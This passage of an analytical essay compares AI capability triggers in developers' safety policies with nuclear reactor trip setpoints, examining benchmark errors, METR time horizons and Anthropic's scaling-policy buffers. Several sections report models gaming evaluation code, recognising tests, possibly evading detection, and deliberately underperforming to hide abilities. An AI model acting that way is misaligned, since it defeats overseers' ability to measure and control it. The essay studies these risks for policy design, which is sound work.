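In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to a newer coding test, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that advice because about 30 percent of the newer test's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Both groups reviewed only flagged tasks, so neither count includes faults that the filter missed.

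Some of these faults lower the score, since a test can require a detail that the instructions never mention and so fail a correct solution. Others raise it, since a test can check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers chose this second kind as the most common issue in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, but the agents did so in only 4.1 percent. The best models' pass rate had reached 80.3 percent, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks.

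In the 80 percent example, suppose that 30 of the 100 questions reject every correct answer. A model at the limit would then score about 56 percent instead of 80:

0.8 × 70 = 56

Even a perfect model could score only 70 percent, so the trigger at 73.4 percent would never act. More questions from the same source would not help if the same share were faulty.

### Readings at the end of the range

A pressure transmitter that reads up to 2,500 psig can't measure how far the pressure exceeds that. An AI test has the same limitation when a model solves nearly all of its tasks. In the Provider Adapter harness, all six of Astra's scores are between 96.7 and 99.9 percent, so the test can hardly distinguish one effort setting from another, or Astra from a stronger model.

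On a percentage score, this error makes a strong model look weaker than it is. METR's time horizon is calculated from a fitted curve, so it can also be much too high. The estimate for Sol is 71 hours, but its upper end is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR trusts the set of tasks behind this estimate only up to 16 hours.

Testers can extend a test's range by adding harder tasks, as Kinniment and colleagues did for METR in November, but the new tasks may measure something different. The update includes open-ended work, such as designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that none of the evaluations AI models designed were useful to METR's staff. A time horizon based on well-defined software tasks would not have predicted that result.

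Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI and Google data on their internal use of AI to argue that the tasks models can handle in real work are much shorter than benchmark trends suggest. He finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, METR's measure would read high for a limit on real research work, and the trigger would act early. The company data would make a better reference standard than another benchmark, but companies choose what to release. Naam says he used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not published figures of the same detail and quality.

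### Tests that a model recognises

An AI model may behave differently in a test than in use because it can sometimes detect that it is being tested, whereas a pressure transmitter responds to a test pressure as it would to the same pressure in an accident. When METR tested Sol, it observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment but gave no figure for the effect on the results.

The direction of this error is uncertain. A model that recognises a test might perform worse than it could, which would make a capability trigger act late, or try harder than usual, which would make the trigger act early. It might also behave more carefully. To measure the error, testers need to observe the model when it does not suspect a test, and they may have no way to confirm when that is the case.

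METR found Sol's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could detect such problems. If future models showed much less of it, METR might become more concerned, because those models could have learned to evade detection. Engineers have no similar reason to distrust a transmitter that shows less drift.

### When the developer supplies the ratings

Some quantities that a trigger might use have no test, so developers rely on ratings. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which grades the company's AI research work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works alone. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August.

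Anthropic derived these figures from internal records such as Slack messages, and its September post on the index noted that its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A plant that calibrated a transmitter against another of the same model would miss any fault the two shared. If a newer model rated the August records, some of the rise could also come from the change of rater. Neither the size nor the direction of this error is public.

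Ratings by people are no more reliable. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times faster, while METR estimated that the whole company's progress had roughly doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make a company faster by the same factor. The gap between 12 and 2 therefore reflects both error and a difference in what the two numbers measure. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a similar survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

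Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### The same questions for a pressure transmitter

| Source of error | Documented size | Effect on the reading | Independent of other errors? | Reference standard | Do past errors predict the next? |
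|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitter | 0.5 to 1.0 percent of span per source in the worked example | Random errors go both ways; tests can reveal a bias | Mostly; engineers add the exceptions | Test gauge of known accuracy | Usually, for the same model in similar conditions |
| Harness | 36 to 80 points | Usually low | No, varies with effort | None agreed | Poorly |
| Elicitation | 45 points from effort alone | Usually low | No, varies with harness | None; best effort unknown | Unclear |
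| Scoring rule | Factor of 24 or more | Low or high, depending on the rule | No, varies with prompts | None agreed | Poorly |
| Faulty questions | 30 to 42 percent of questions | Both ways | No, models share the faults | Expert review | Only on the same unchanged test |
| Range | Upper end of 11,400 hours | Low for a percentage, either way for a fitted curve | No, varies with scoring | Longer tasks with human times | No, grows as models improve |
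| Test recognition | No figure | Uncertain | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| Self-rating | 12 times against 2 for staff, partly different quantities; no figure for AI raters | Probably high for staff, unknown for AI | Unknown | Independent ratings of the same work | Unknown |

The square-root-sum-of-squares rule needs errors that are independent and average zero. Harness and elicitation errors usually lower the reading, so an engineer would treat them as biases and add them outside the root. They also fail the test of independence. Take Astra's lowest score, 17.5 percent, as the starting point. Changing only the harness adds 80.5 points, and changing only the effort, from low to max, adds 45.2. The two rules for combining them predict:

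root-sum-square: √(80.5² + 45.2²) = 92.3 points

plain addition: 80.5 + 45.2 = 125.7 points

Changing both raises the score by 81.1 points, and neither plain addition nor root-sum-square describes how these errors combine. Plain addition, the cautious rule for a pressure channel, gives a score above 100 percent. Root-sum-square also overestimates the increase, which would be safe here, but only because the score cannot exceed 100 percent.

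The 95/95 criterion fails for a different reason: it needs a random sample from a population that includes the next case. Suppose an engineer treats the harness gaps for Sol and Astra, 25.0 and 35.9 points, as two readings of one error. The average is 30.5 points and the standard deviation is 7.7. For two readings, the tolerance factor *k* is 37.67, which gives an interval of 290 points on either side of the average, on a 100-point scale. More models would narrow the interval, but each is a new product with new training, and these two gaps come from different sets of games.

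Treating one of the gaps as a known bias doesn't settle the trigger value either, because the value depends on which gap is chosen. In the 80 percent example, the trigger would be 80 − 6.6 − 25.0 = 48.4 percent with Sol's gap and 37.5 percent with Astra's. The difference of 10.9 percentage points is larger than the 6.6-point sampling margin.

The scoring error changed even more between models. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an article labelled as AI-generated, gives METR's estimates for GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, as 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with the exploits counted. Counting the exploits therefore multiplied the estimate by 2.3, compared with at least 24 for Sol. Evidence from one model can still help in assessing a closely related one. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly by its earlier findings on GPT-5, after concluding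 that nothing critical to the risk had changed in the newer model's architecture or training incentives. A plant owner makes a similar argument when using drift records from the same make of transmitter, but the owner has far more units and far fewer changes between them.

### What comparisons and combined indices can recover

The best argument against treating these errors as unknowable is that developers can measure the harness error on each new model instead of predicting it from older ones. ARC Prize's runs of Astra at max effort cost $26,098 in the Standard harness and $17,332 in the Provider Adapter, small sums for a company that trains such models. Measuring turns an unknown error into a known range, and testers can do the same for other errors by auditing questions before relying on them and publishing results under each marking rule.

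Errors that make absolute scores useless can still leave comparisons between models valid. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an account by the software agency Digital Applied, reports that correcting FrontierMath raised scores across the board but left the rankings mostly unchanged. Faults that affect every model alike mostly cancel when deciding which model is better, but not when deciding whether a model has reached 80 percent.

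Combining many tests removes some of the errors specific to each. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, merges benchmark results into one score. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) implies that a trigger based only on software engineering tests would overstate the general ability of Anthropic's Claude models, and one based only on mathematics tests would understate it.

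Averaging leaves any error that the tests share. If each test has an independent error with a standard deviation of 8 points, and all of them share another of 6 points, then:

one test: √(6² + 8²) = 10 points

average of ten tests: √(6² + 8² ÷ 10) = 6.5 points

No number of tests would bring the figure below 6. Anthropic's version of the index, which METR used to estimate the company's acceleration, has a shared error of this kind. Infobae reports that METR warned the index might exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also thought that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look high. Further automation of research could instead raise the true figure.

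METR's overall range for the acceleration is only somewhat wider than its statistical interval. The extra width is METR's judgment of the errors that the interval leaves out, and Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking that judgment. Controlled comparisons would be easier to check, but they work only where testers can create both of the conditions being compared. Testers can do this for a harness setting by switching it on and off, but they cannot yet produce a score from the best possible elicitation or be sure that a model has not recognised the test.

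## What an AI trigger would need in place of each allowance

Instrument error is a small part of the distance between a reactor's trip setpoint and the damage it guards against. In the pressure example, engineers start from a barrier that must not fail, use an accident model to find when the trip must act, allow for the delay, and finally subtract 16 psi for the instruments. An AI trigger needs a substitute at each step.

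### An agreed harm

The NRC and plant owners can argue about pressures because they agree that radioactive material must stay behind its barriers. AI developers and regulators would need an equally clear harm to prevent. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public rules for handling dangerous capabilities, gave as examples thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it (Anthropic, 2023). The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) instead gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. A regulator could apply the 2023 wording more easily.

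A harm of this kind comes too late to be a safety limit. The limit of 2,735 psig protects steel, and pressure would reach it well after passing the trip setpoint but well before anyone outside the plant was in danger. The barriers around an AI model are the security that keeps thieves from copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the filters that block dangerous requests, and people's ability to notice and stop a model that misbehaves. A safety limit for AI would be the point at which one of these barriers fails.

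Some of Anthropic's thresholds have roughly this form. One applies to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The threshold specifies who gets the help and what they could do with it, but it uses the word "significantly" where a reactor limit has a number.

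### A model that leads from a score to the harm

To set an analytical limit, an AI developer would need a model that links measured capability to harm, as a counterpart to the reactor's accident analysis. One candidate model covers AI that speeds up AI research, where the danger is that capabilities advance faster than every safeguard.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when such progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. Their condition is a product of three terms:

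return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain per unit of efficiency > 1

Efficiency here means algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half the computing power to train a model of the same ability. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the first term is about 1. For the third term, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points each time the effective computing power behind a model grows 2.7-fold. That leaves one unknown:

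research gain per index point > 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) = 0.15

Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from a recent model, when estimates for early 2025 were not clearly above zero:

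ln(4) ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9 percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback is still too weak, though it appears to be strengthening.

This resembles the limit on departure from nucleate boiling (DNB). A steam film on a fuel rod changes how heat leaves the rod, and damage can follow quickly, though the film itself releases no radioactivity. A product above 1 would likewise change how AI progress behaves. The threshold divided by the current estimate is about 1.8. This corresponds to the DNB ratio, which must stay above 1 by enough to cover the errors.

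The errors are larger than that margin. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. With that figure, the first term is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, which the 9 percent estimate already exceeds. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI rose 100-fold in six months. If effort grew fivefold a year, the threshold would be about 23 percent.

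The average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 points, the gain per point would have been 17 percent. Cunningham and colleagues stress that they have almost no direct evidence for this term. They ask AI companies to publish their spending on researchers, experiments and AI labour, and suggest a randomized trial to measure how much research a more capable model adds.

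Passing the threshold doesn't necessarily lead to a runaway, either. Suppose training consists of two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step free would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They also think acceleration could stay confined to tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimizing code, and do little for broader abilities.

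*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), another theoretical study, raises a problem for any limit on a capability score. In the study, self-amplification depends on the structure of the research process and need not begin at any particular level of capability. It can start before anyone sees progress speed up, and fast progress can occur without it. Improvements that companies share can make the industry self-amplifying when no single company is, so a trigger on one company's models could miss it.

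Reactor engineers solved a similar problem for departure from nucleate boiling (DNB) by setting limits on combinations of readings. For AI, the readings would include the strength of the feedback, how much of each improvement carries over to the next model, the length of a development cycle, and how quickly further progress becomes harder.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research relies on the outcome instead. It has two tests. The first is whether models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is whether the company observes or expects advances in AI capabilities at twice the baseline rate, plausibly because of automation and in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. The baseline is the faster of two rates, the one Anthropic would have expected and the best it has seen, without much help from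 AI, over at least three generations of models. If effective computing power normally grew 9-fold in a year, a doubled rate would mean 81-fold growth in the same time.

According to Anthropic, readers could take the February 2026 version of the threshold to mean that researchers' productivity had doubled. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress had doubled. The difference is large, because doubling one input to research doesn't necessarily double the output.

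A rate of progress also takes time to measure. Suppose an index normally rises by 1 point a month and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of 2.8 points. After the rate doubles, the index gains one extra point a month, so the extra gain takes nearly five months to exceed 1.645 standard errors. By then the index has risen about 9 points. Anthropic can act sooner because its threshold includes an expected doubling, but it would then be relying on a forecast.

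The feedback condition would give earlier warning than the doubled rate, but the doubled rate is easier to observe. We can't yet use either to determine which time horizon or test score is dangerous. Until a better model exists, a developer and a regulator would have to choose the threshold by judgment and record their reasons, as engineers do for a bounding term.

### Bounds that add up in full

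The 2018 ISA standard lets engineers use a documented upper bound where data are too few for statistics. The same rule could cover AI errors. Harness, effort and scoring errors depend on one another, so their bounds should be added in full rather than combined by the square-root-sum-of-squares rule, which treats errors as partly cancelling. For a time horizon, which grows by multiplication, adding bounds in full means multiplying their factors.

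Only errors that make the reading too low need an allowance, since those are the ones that delay the trigger. METR has published sizes for several errors in its time horizons, and their directions differ:

| Source of error | Size | Does it delay a trigger on the 50 percent horizon? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | It can |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Other reasonable curves lower the horizon by up to 35 percent | No, the reading is too high |
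| Human times | Probably too long, because the people timed lacked context | No, the reading is too high |
| Type of work | Horizons 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer tasks | Not for a harm that depends on such tasks |

The choice of curve matters more if the limit applies to tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In the same comparison, METR found that other curves raise the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent. An engineer would need an allowance of a factor of 2 for a trigger at 80 percent but none for a trigger at 50 percent.

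The last row of the table is a reason to choose the measured quantity based on the harm. METR found horizons in mathematics similar to those in software, but a trigger based on software tasks would act very early for a harm that required a model to operate ordinary programs by looking at a screen.

No one has published a bound on the error from weak elicitation, but a policy can build one into its definition of a dangerous model. In 2023, Anthropic treated a model as dangerous if it could reach the listed abilities after further work costing less than 1 percent of its training cost, partly because a thief could remove a model's safety training for less than that. The rule doesn't give the size of the error in points, but it sets how much effort testers must make before they may call a score low.

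### Old models as test gauges

Drift in an AI test's results comes from changes in the test as well as in the model. Testers replace faulty tasks, change the harness and correct their calculations, any of which can alter the score even when the model stays the same. They can detect this by rerunning the test on a stored model with fixed weights, just as technicians detect drift in a transmitter by checking it against a gauge of known accuracy.

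METR did something close to this in January 2026, when it enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated older models' horizons. It attributed the changes in the estimates mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and only a small share to new testing software.

Suppose a reference model had a horizon of 5 hours on the old test and has one of 4 hours on the new test. If the new test reads 20 percent low at every horizon, a trigger fixed at 23.5 hours would act at 29.4 hours on the old scale. With horizons doubling every four months, that is a delay of about 1.3 months. The developer could set an as-found tolerance for the reference model in advance. If the change exceeded that tolerance, someone would have to find the cause before the next new model is tested.

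A reference model is useful only for tasks near its own level. One with a horizon of 5 hours solves few of the tasks that take people 40 hours, so its results can't show whether those tasks have become easier or harder to pass. METR also notes that models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but says this makes the error bars on comparisons between models only a bit smaller.

### Growth before the stop takes effect

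A reactor channel measures pressure continuously, but an AI developer tests at intervals, so a model can cross the trigger the day after a test. The response time of an AI trigger therefore includes the wait until the next test, the test itself, the decision, and the time needed to stop.

Suppose a developer tests every three months, takes two weeks over each test, and needs two more weeks to decide and stop. The total is four months, and the test could take longer than two weeks. METR could in theory finish its roughly 1,000 runs in about a day, but because of broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and manual checks for cheating, it usually needs at least one or two weeks. METR also doesn't promise to test every model, and its page has listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon. A trigger would need to make a completed test a condition of using the model, as technical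 specifications do for a protection channel.

Now suppose that the parties agree that no model's time horizon may exceed 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. If horizons double every four months, a model at 80 hours when the delay begins reaches 160 hours as the stop takes effect. The analytical limit is therefore 80 hours. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview was 3.4 times the estimate, and if the same factor serves as the bound on measurement error:

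trigger = 160 ÷ 2 ÷ 3.4 = 23.5 hours

The result depends strongly on both the growth rate and the delay. METR calculated in January 2026 that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The table also includes a delay of seven months, for a developer who tests only every six:

| Doubling time | Delay | Analytical limit | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 80 hours | 23.5 hours |
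| 89 days | 4 months | 62 hours | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 7 months | 48 hours | 14 hours |
| 89 days | 7 months | 30 hours | 9 hours |

In May 2026, METR trusted its suite only up to 16 hours, and with the shorter delay, both triggers lie above that limit. The developer would be setting a trip where the instrument can't distinguish one value from another. A more cautious trigger at 16 hours would be within the range, but Mythos Preview had already reached it, with a measurement of "at least 16 hours".

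Longer tasks would extend the range and narrow the error. If they reduced the error factor from 3.4 to METR's usual 2, the trigger would rise to 40 hours. Faisal's article gives a work week for GPT-6 Astra on the updated suite, which is almost exactly 40 hours, so the current frontier would be at the trigger even with the better instrument.

Some evidence arrives too slowly to be used in any trigger. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models help people with biological work, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish (Anthropic, 2026). Such a trial can still improve the harm model, much as experiments on heated rods support the DNB correlation.

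### The buffer in Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's 2023 policy contained an explicit margin. The company measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power that a model would have needed without improvements in technique. It would test after every 4-fold increase and design the tests to trigger 6-fold below the level of concern. In the worst case, a model just below the trigger at one test would be almost 4 times past it at the next:

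remaining room = 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

Anthropic explained the extra room as a way to let training continue safely during the tests. The factor of 1.5 was therefore mostly an allowance for delay, but it also had to cover any error in the tests. At the ninefold yearly growth that the company now uses as an illustration, growth by a factor of 1.5 takes about two months.

The policy also said that if a trigger was reached without the required security in place, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the tests had been too cautious, the company would write new ones and amend the policy before going on. If the model was close to the danger level, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If it had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. To a setpoint engineer, rewriting the tests and amending the policy is the weakest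 of these responses, because it lets the company move its own setpoint after a trip. A plant owner who wants a higher trip setpoint normally has to justify it to the NRC.

Under one trigger, Anthropic would treat a model as showing early signs of self-replication if it succeeded on 50 percent of a list of tasks. The company replaced that list, which it described as a placeholder, within about a year.

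In a review published in October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the 6-fold buffer. It said its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting a model reason step by step, and one round had finished three days late. Anthropic judged the risk from all these lapses to be minimal, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

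According to the table above, a longer interval needs a lower trigger. Better elicitation may have justified the longer interval, but the review includes no larger buffer to offset it.

### From a fixed level to a burden of proof

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and said that fixed capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high.

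In such cases, the company has applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It handled research automation similarly. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

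Acting unless the evidence rules out danger is also a kind of margin. A developer who acts when the upper end of an interval reaches the limit does the same as one who divides the limit by 3.4, but the second developer has written down the 3.4, so others can check it before a model is tested. A company that promises only to act when it cannot rule out danger still decides for itself how much doubt is enough.

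This approach has also worked mainly where the action wasn't too burdensome. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards when it considered the burden reasonable. A pause is much more burdensome, and the current policy is far more conditional about it. Unlike a reactor trip, which doesn't depend on what other plants are doing, the commitment to pause depends partly on competitors. Anthropic commits to delay development if it has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, though the company remains free to pause in other circumstances.

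### When the trigger is always tripped

The bounds can grow until the trigger is useless. METR's two ways of marking exploits changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of at least 24. If an engineer added that bound to the 160-hour example:

trigger = 160 ÷ 2 ÷ (3.4 × 24) = about 1 hour

GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, would have set off the trigger in August 2025. Critics could fairly object that a trigger that every model has set off for more than a year provides no information about any of them.

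Part of the reply is that the parties can choose the marking rule before the test, so this factor doesn't have to be an unknown error. If they count exploits as successes, the reading errs on the high side and needs no allowance for marking. Sol's reading is 11.3 hours under METR's usual rule, which is below the 23.5-hour trigger, but more than 270 hours if exploits count as successes. Choosing the rule after the result would therefore let the developer decide whether the trigger is met.

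The action can also come in steps. At Diablo Canyon, for example, PG&E cut power to 60 percent instead of shutting down. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements. A developer whose model is near a wide margin could restrict who uses it, or limit its use in AI research, while testers reduce the measurement error.

The harder part of the objection concerns the consequences of a needless trip. When a reactor trips needlessly, its owner loses some electricity output and other plants make up the shortfall. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could be less safe. The company has a commercial interest in that argument, but the problem is real for a trigger that binds only one developer. This is a reason to apply the trigger to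 all developers. It hardly justifies a smaller error factor, because competition doesn't make the test more accurate.

### A measured object that can respond

No margin covers a model that deliberately underperforms. In 2023, Anthropic expected that a misaligned model at a higher level might hide its abilities under some tests. In its current policy, Anthropic writes that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. It also warns that AI systems may by then be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments, which could make the evidence suspect.

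Reactor practice has no equivalent, and the usual remedy of adding channels gives little protection. Four tests of the same model would all be affected by its reasons for scoring low, just as the plate error affected all three narrow-range channels at Diablo Canyon. People found that error through a reading that depended on the plate much less. For AI, such a reading might be the amount of real work a model completes for its developer, or the rate at which new models improve. If a model hid its ability in tests but used it at work, its test scores would conflict with that reading. Its developer should then treat the higher reading as correct until someone explains the difference.

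This would not catch a model that held back everywhere. A capability trigger would then fail, and safety would depend on whatever monitoring and access controls were already in place.

### Compute as the measured quantity

A developer can count the computing operations used in training far more precisely than it can measure a model's ability, and the model can't alter the count by behaving differently. But the count is only weakly linked to harm. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the basic language performance of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

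If efficiency triples each year, a compute limit that matches a dangerous ability today will be 9 times too high in two years. An engineer would call this drift in a known direction and lower the limit on a schedule. But estimates of the yearly gain for leading models range from 2.5-fold, for the first stage of training, to tenfold, for the whole process. After two years, the limit would have to be lowered by a factor of between 6 and 100. Even if the developer had counted compute exactly, the total error would then exceed the factor of 3.4 for the time horizon.

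Effective compute is meant to correct for better techniques. But to calculate it, a developer has to track how capable its models are, which brings back the errors that plain compute avoids.

Compute is better suited to deciding when to test, as it did in Anthropic's 4-fold rule, than to setting a final limit, where there is less room for error. A fixed ceiling on compute could also serve as a backup if the tests fail, as V. C. Summer's fixed high-power trip still acts when power rises too slowly for the rate trip.

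### Safety cases

The remaining objection is that a trigger shouldn't be a single number. In its current policy, Anthropic asks for a strong argument that a developer has contained the risk, often called a safety case. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a threshold has been passed. In a safety case, a developer can combine test scores, security measures and evidence about a model's behaviour, and can explain why a particular error doesn't matter. This flexibility is valuable because the harness and marking errors changed so much between recent models.

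It also makes it easier for the developer to persuade itself. Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and thinks third parties should ideally judge the arguments. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each risk report and send their approval to the board and a separate trust. The board and the trust must also approve the report if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the research threshold and its public version omits important information, or when the trust requests a review.

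Nuclear plants use both methods together. The safety analysis report is a long argument that the plant is safe, and it includes a set of analytical limits. The argument is made before the reactor starts, when there is time to dispute it, and the trip then acts without anyone revisiting it. An AI safety case could likewise end with a list of the readings for which it holds. If the case assumed a time horizon below 80 hours, the developer would have to stop relying on it once the reading reached 23.5 hours, even if everyone involved still found it convincing.
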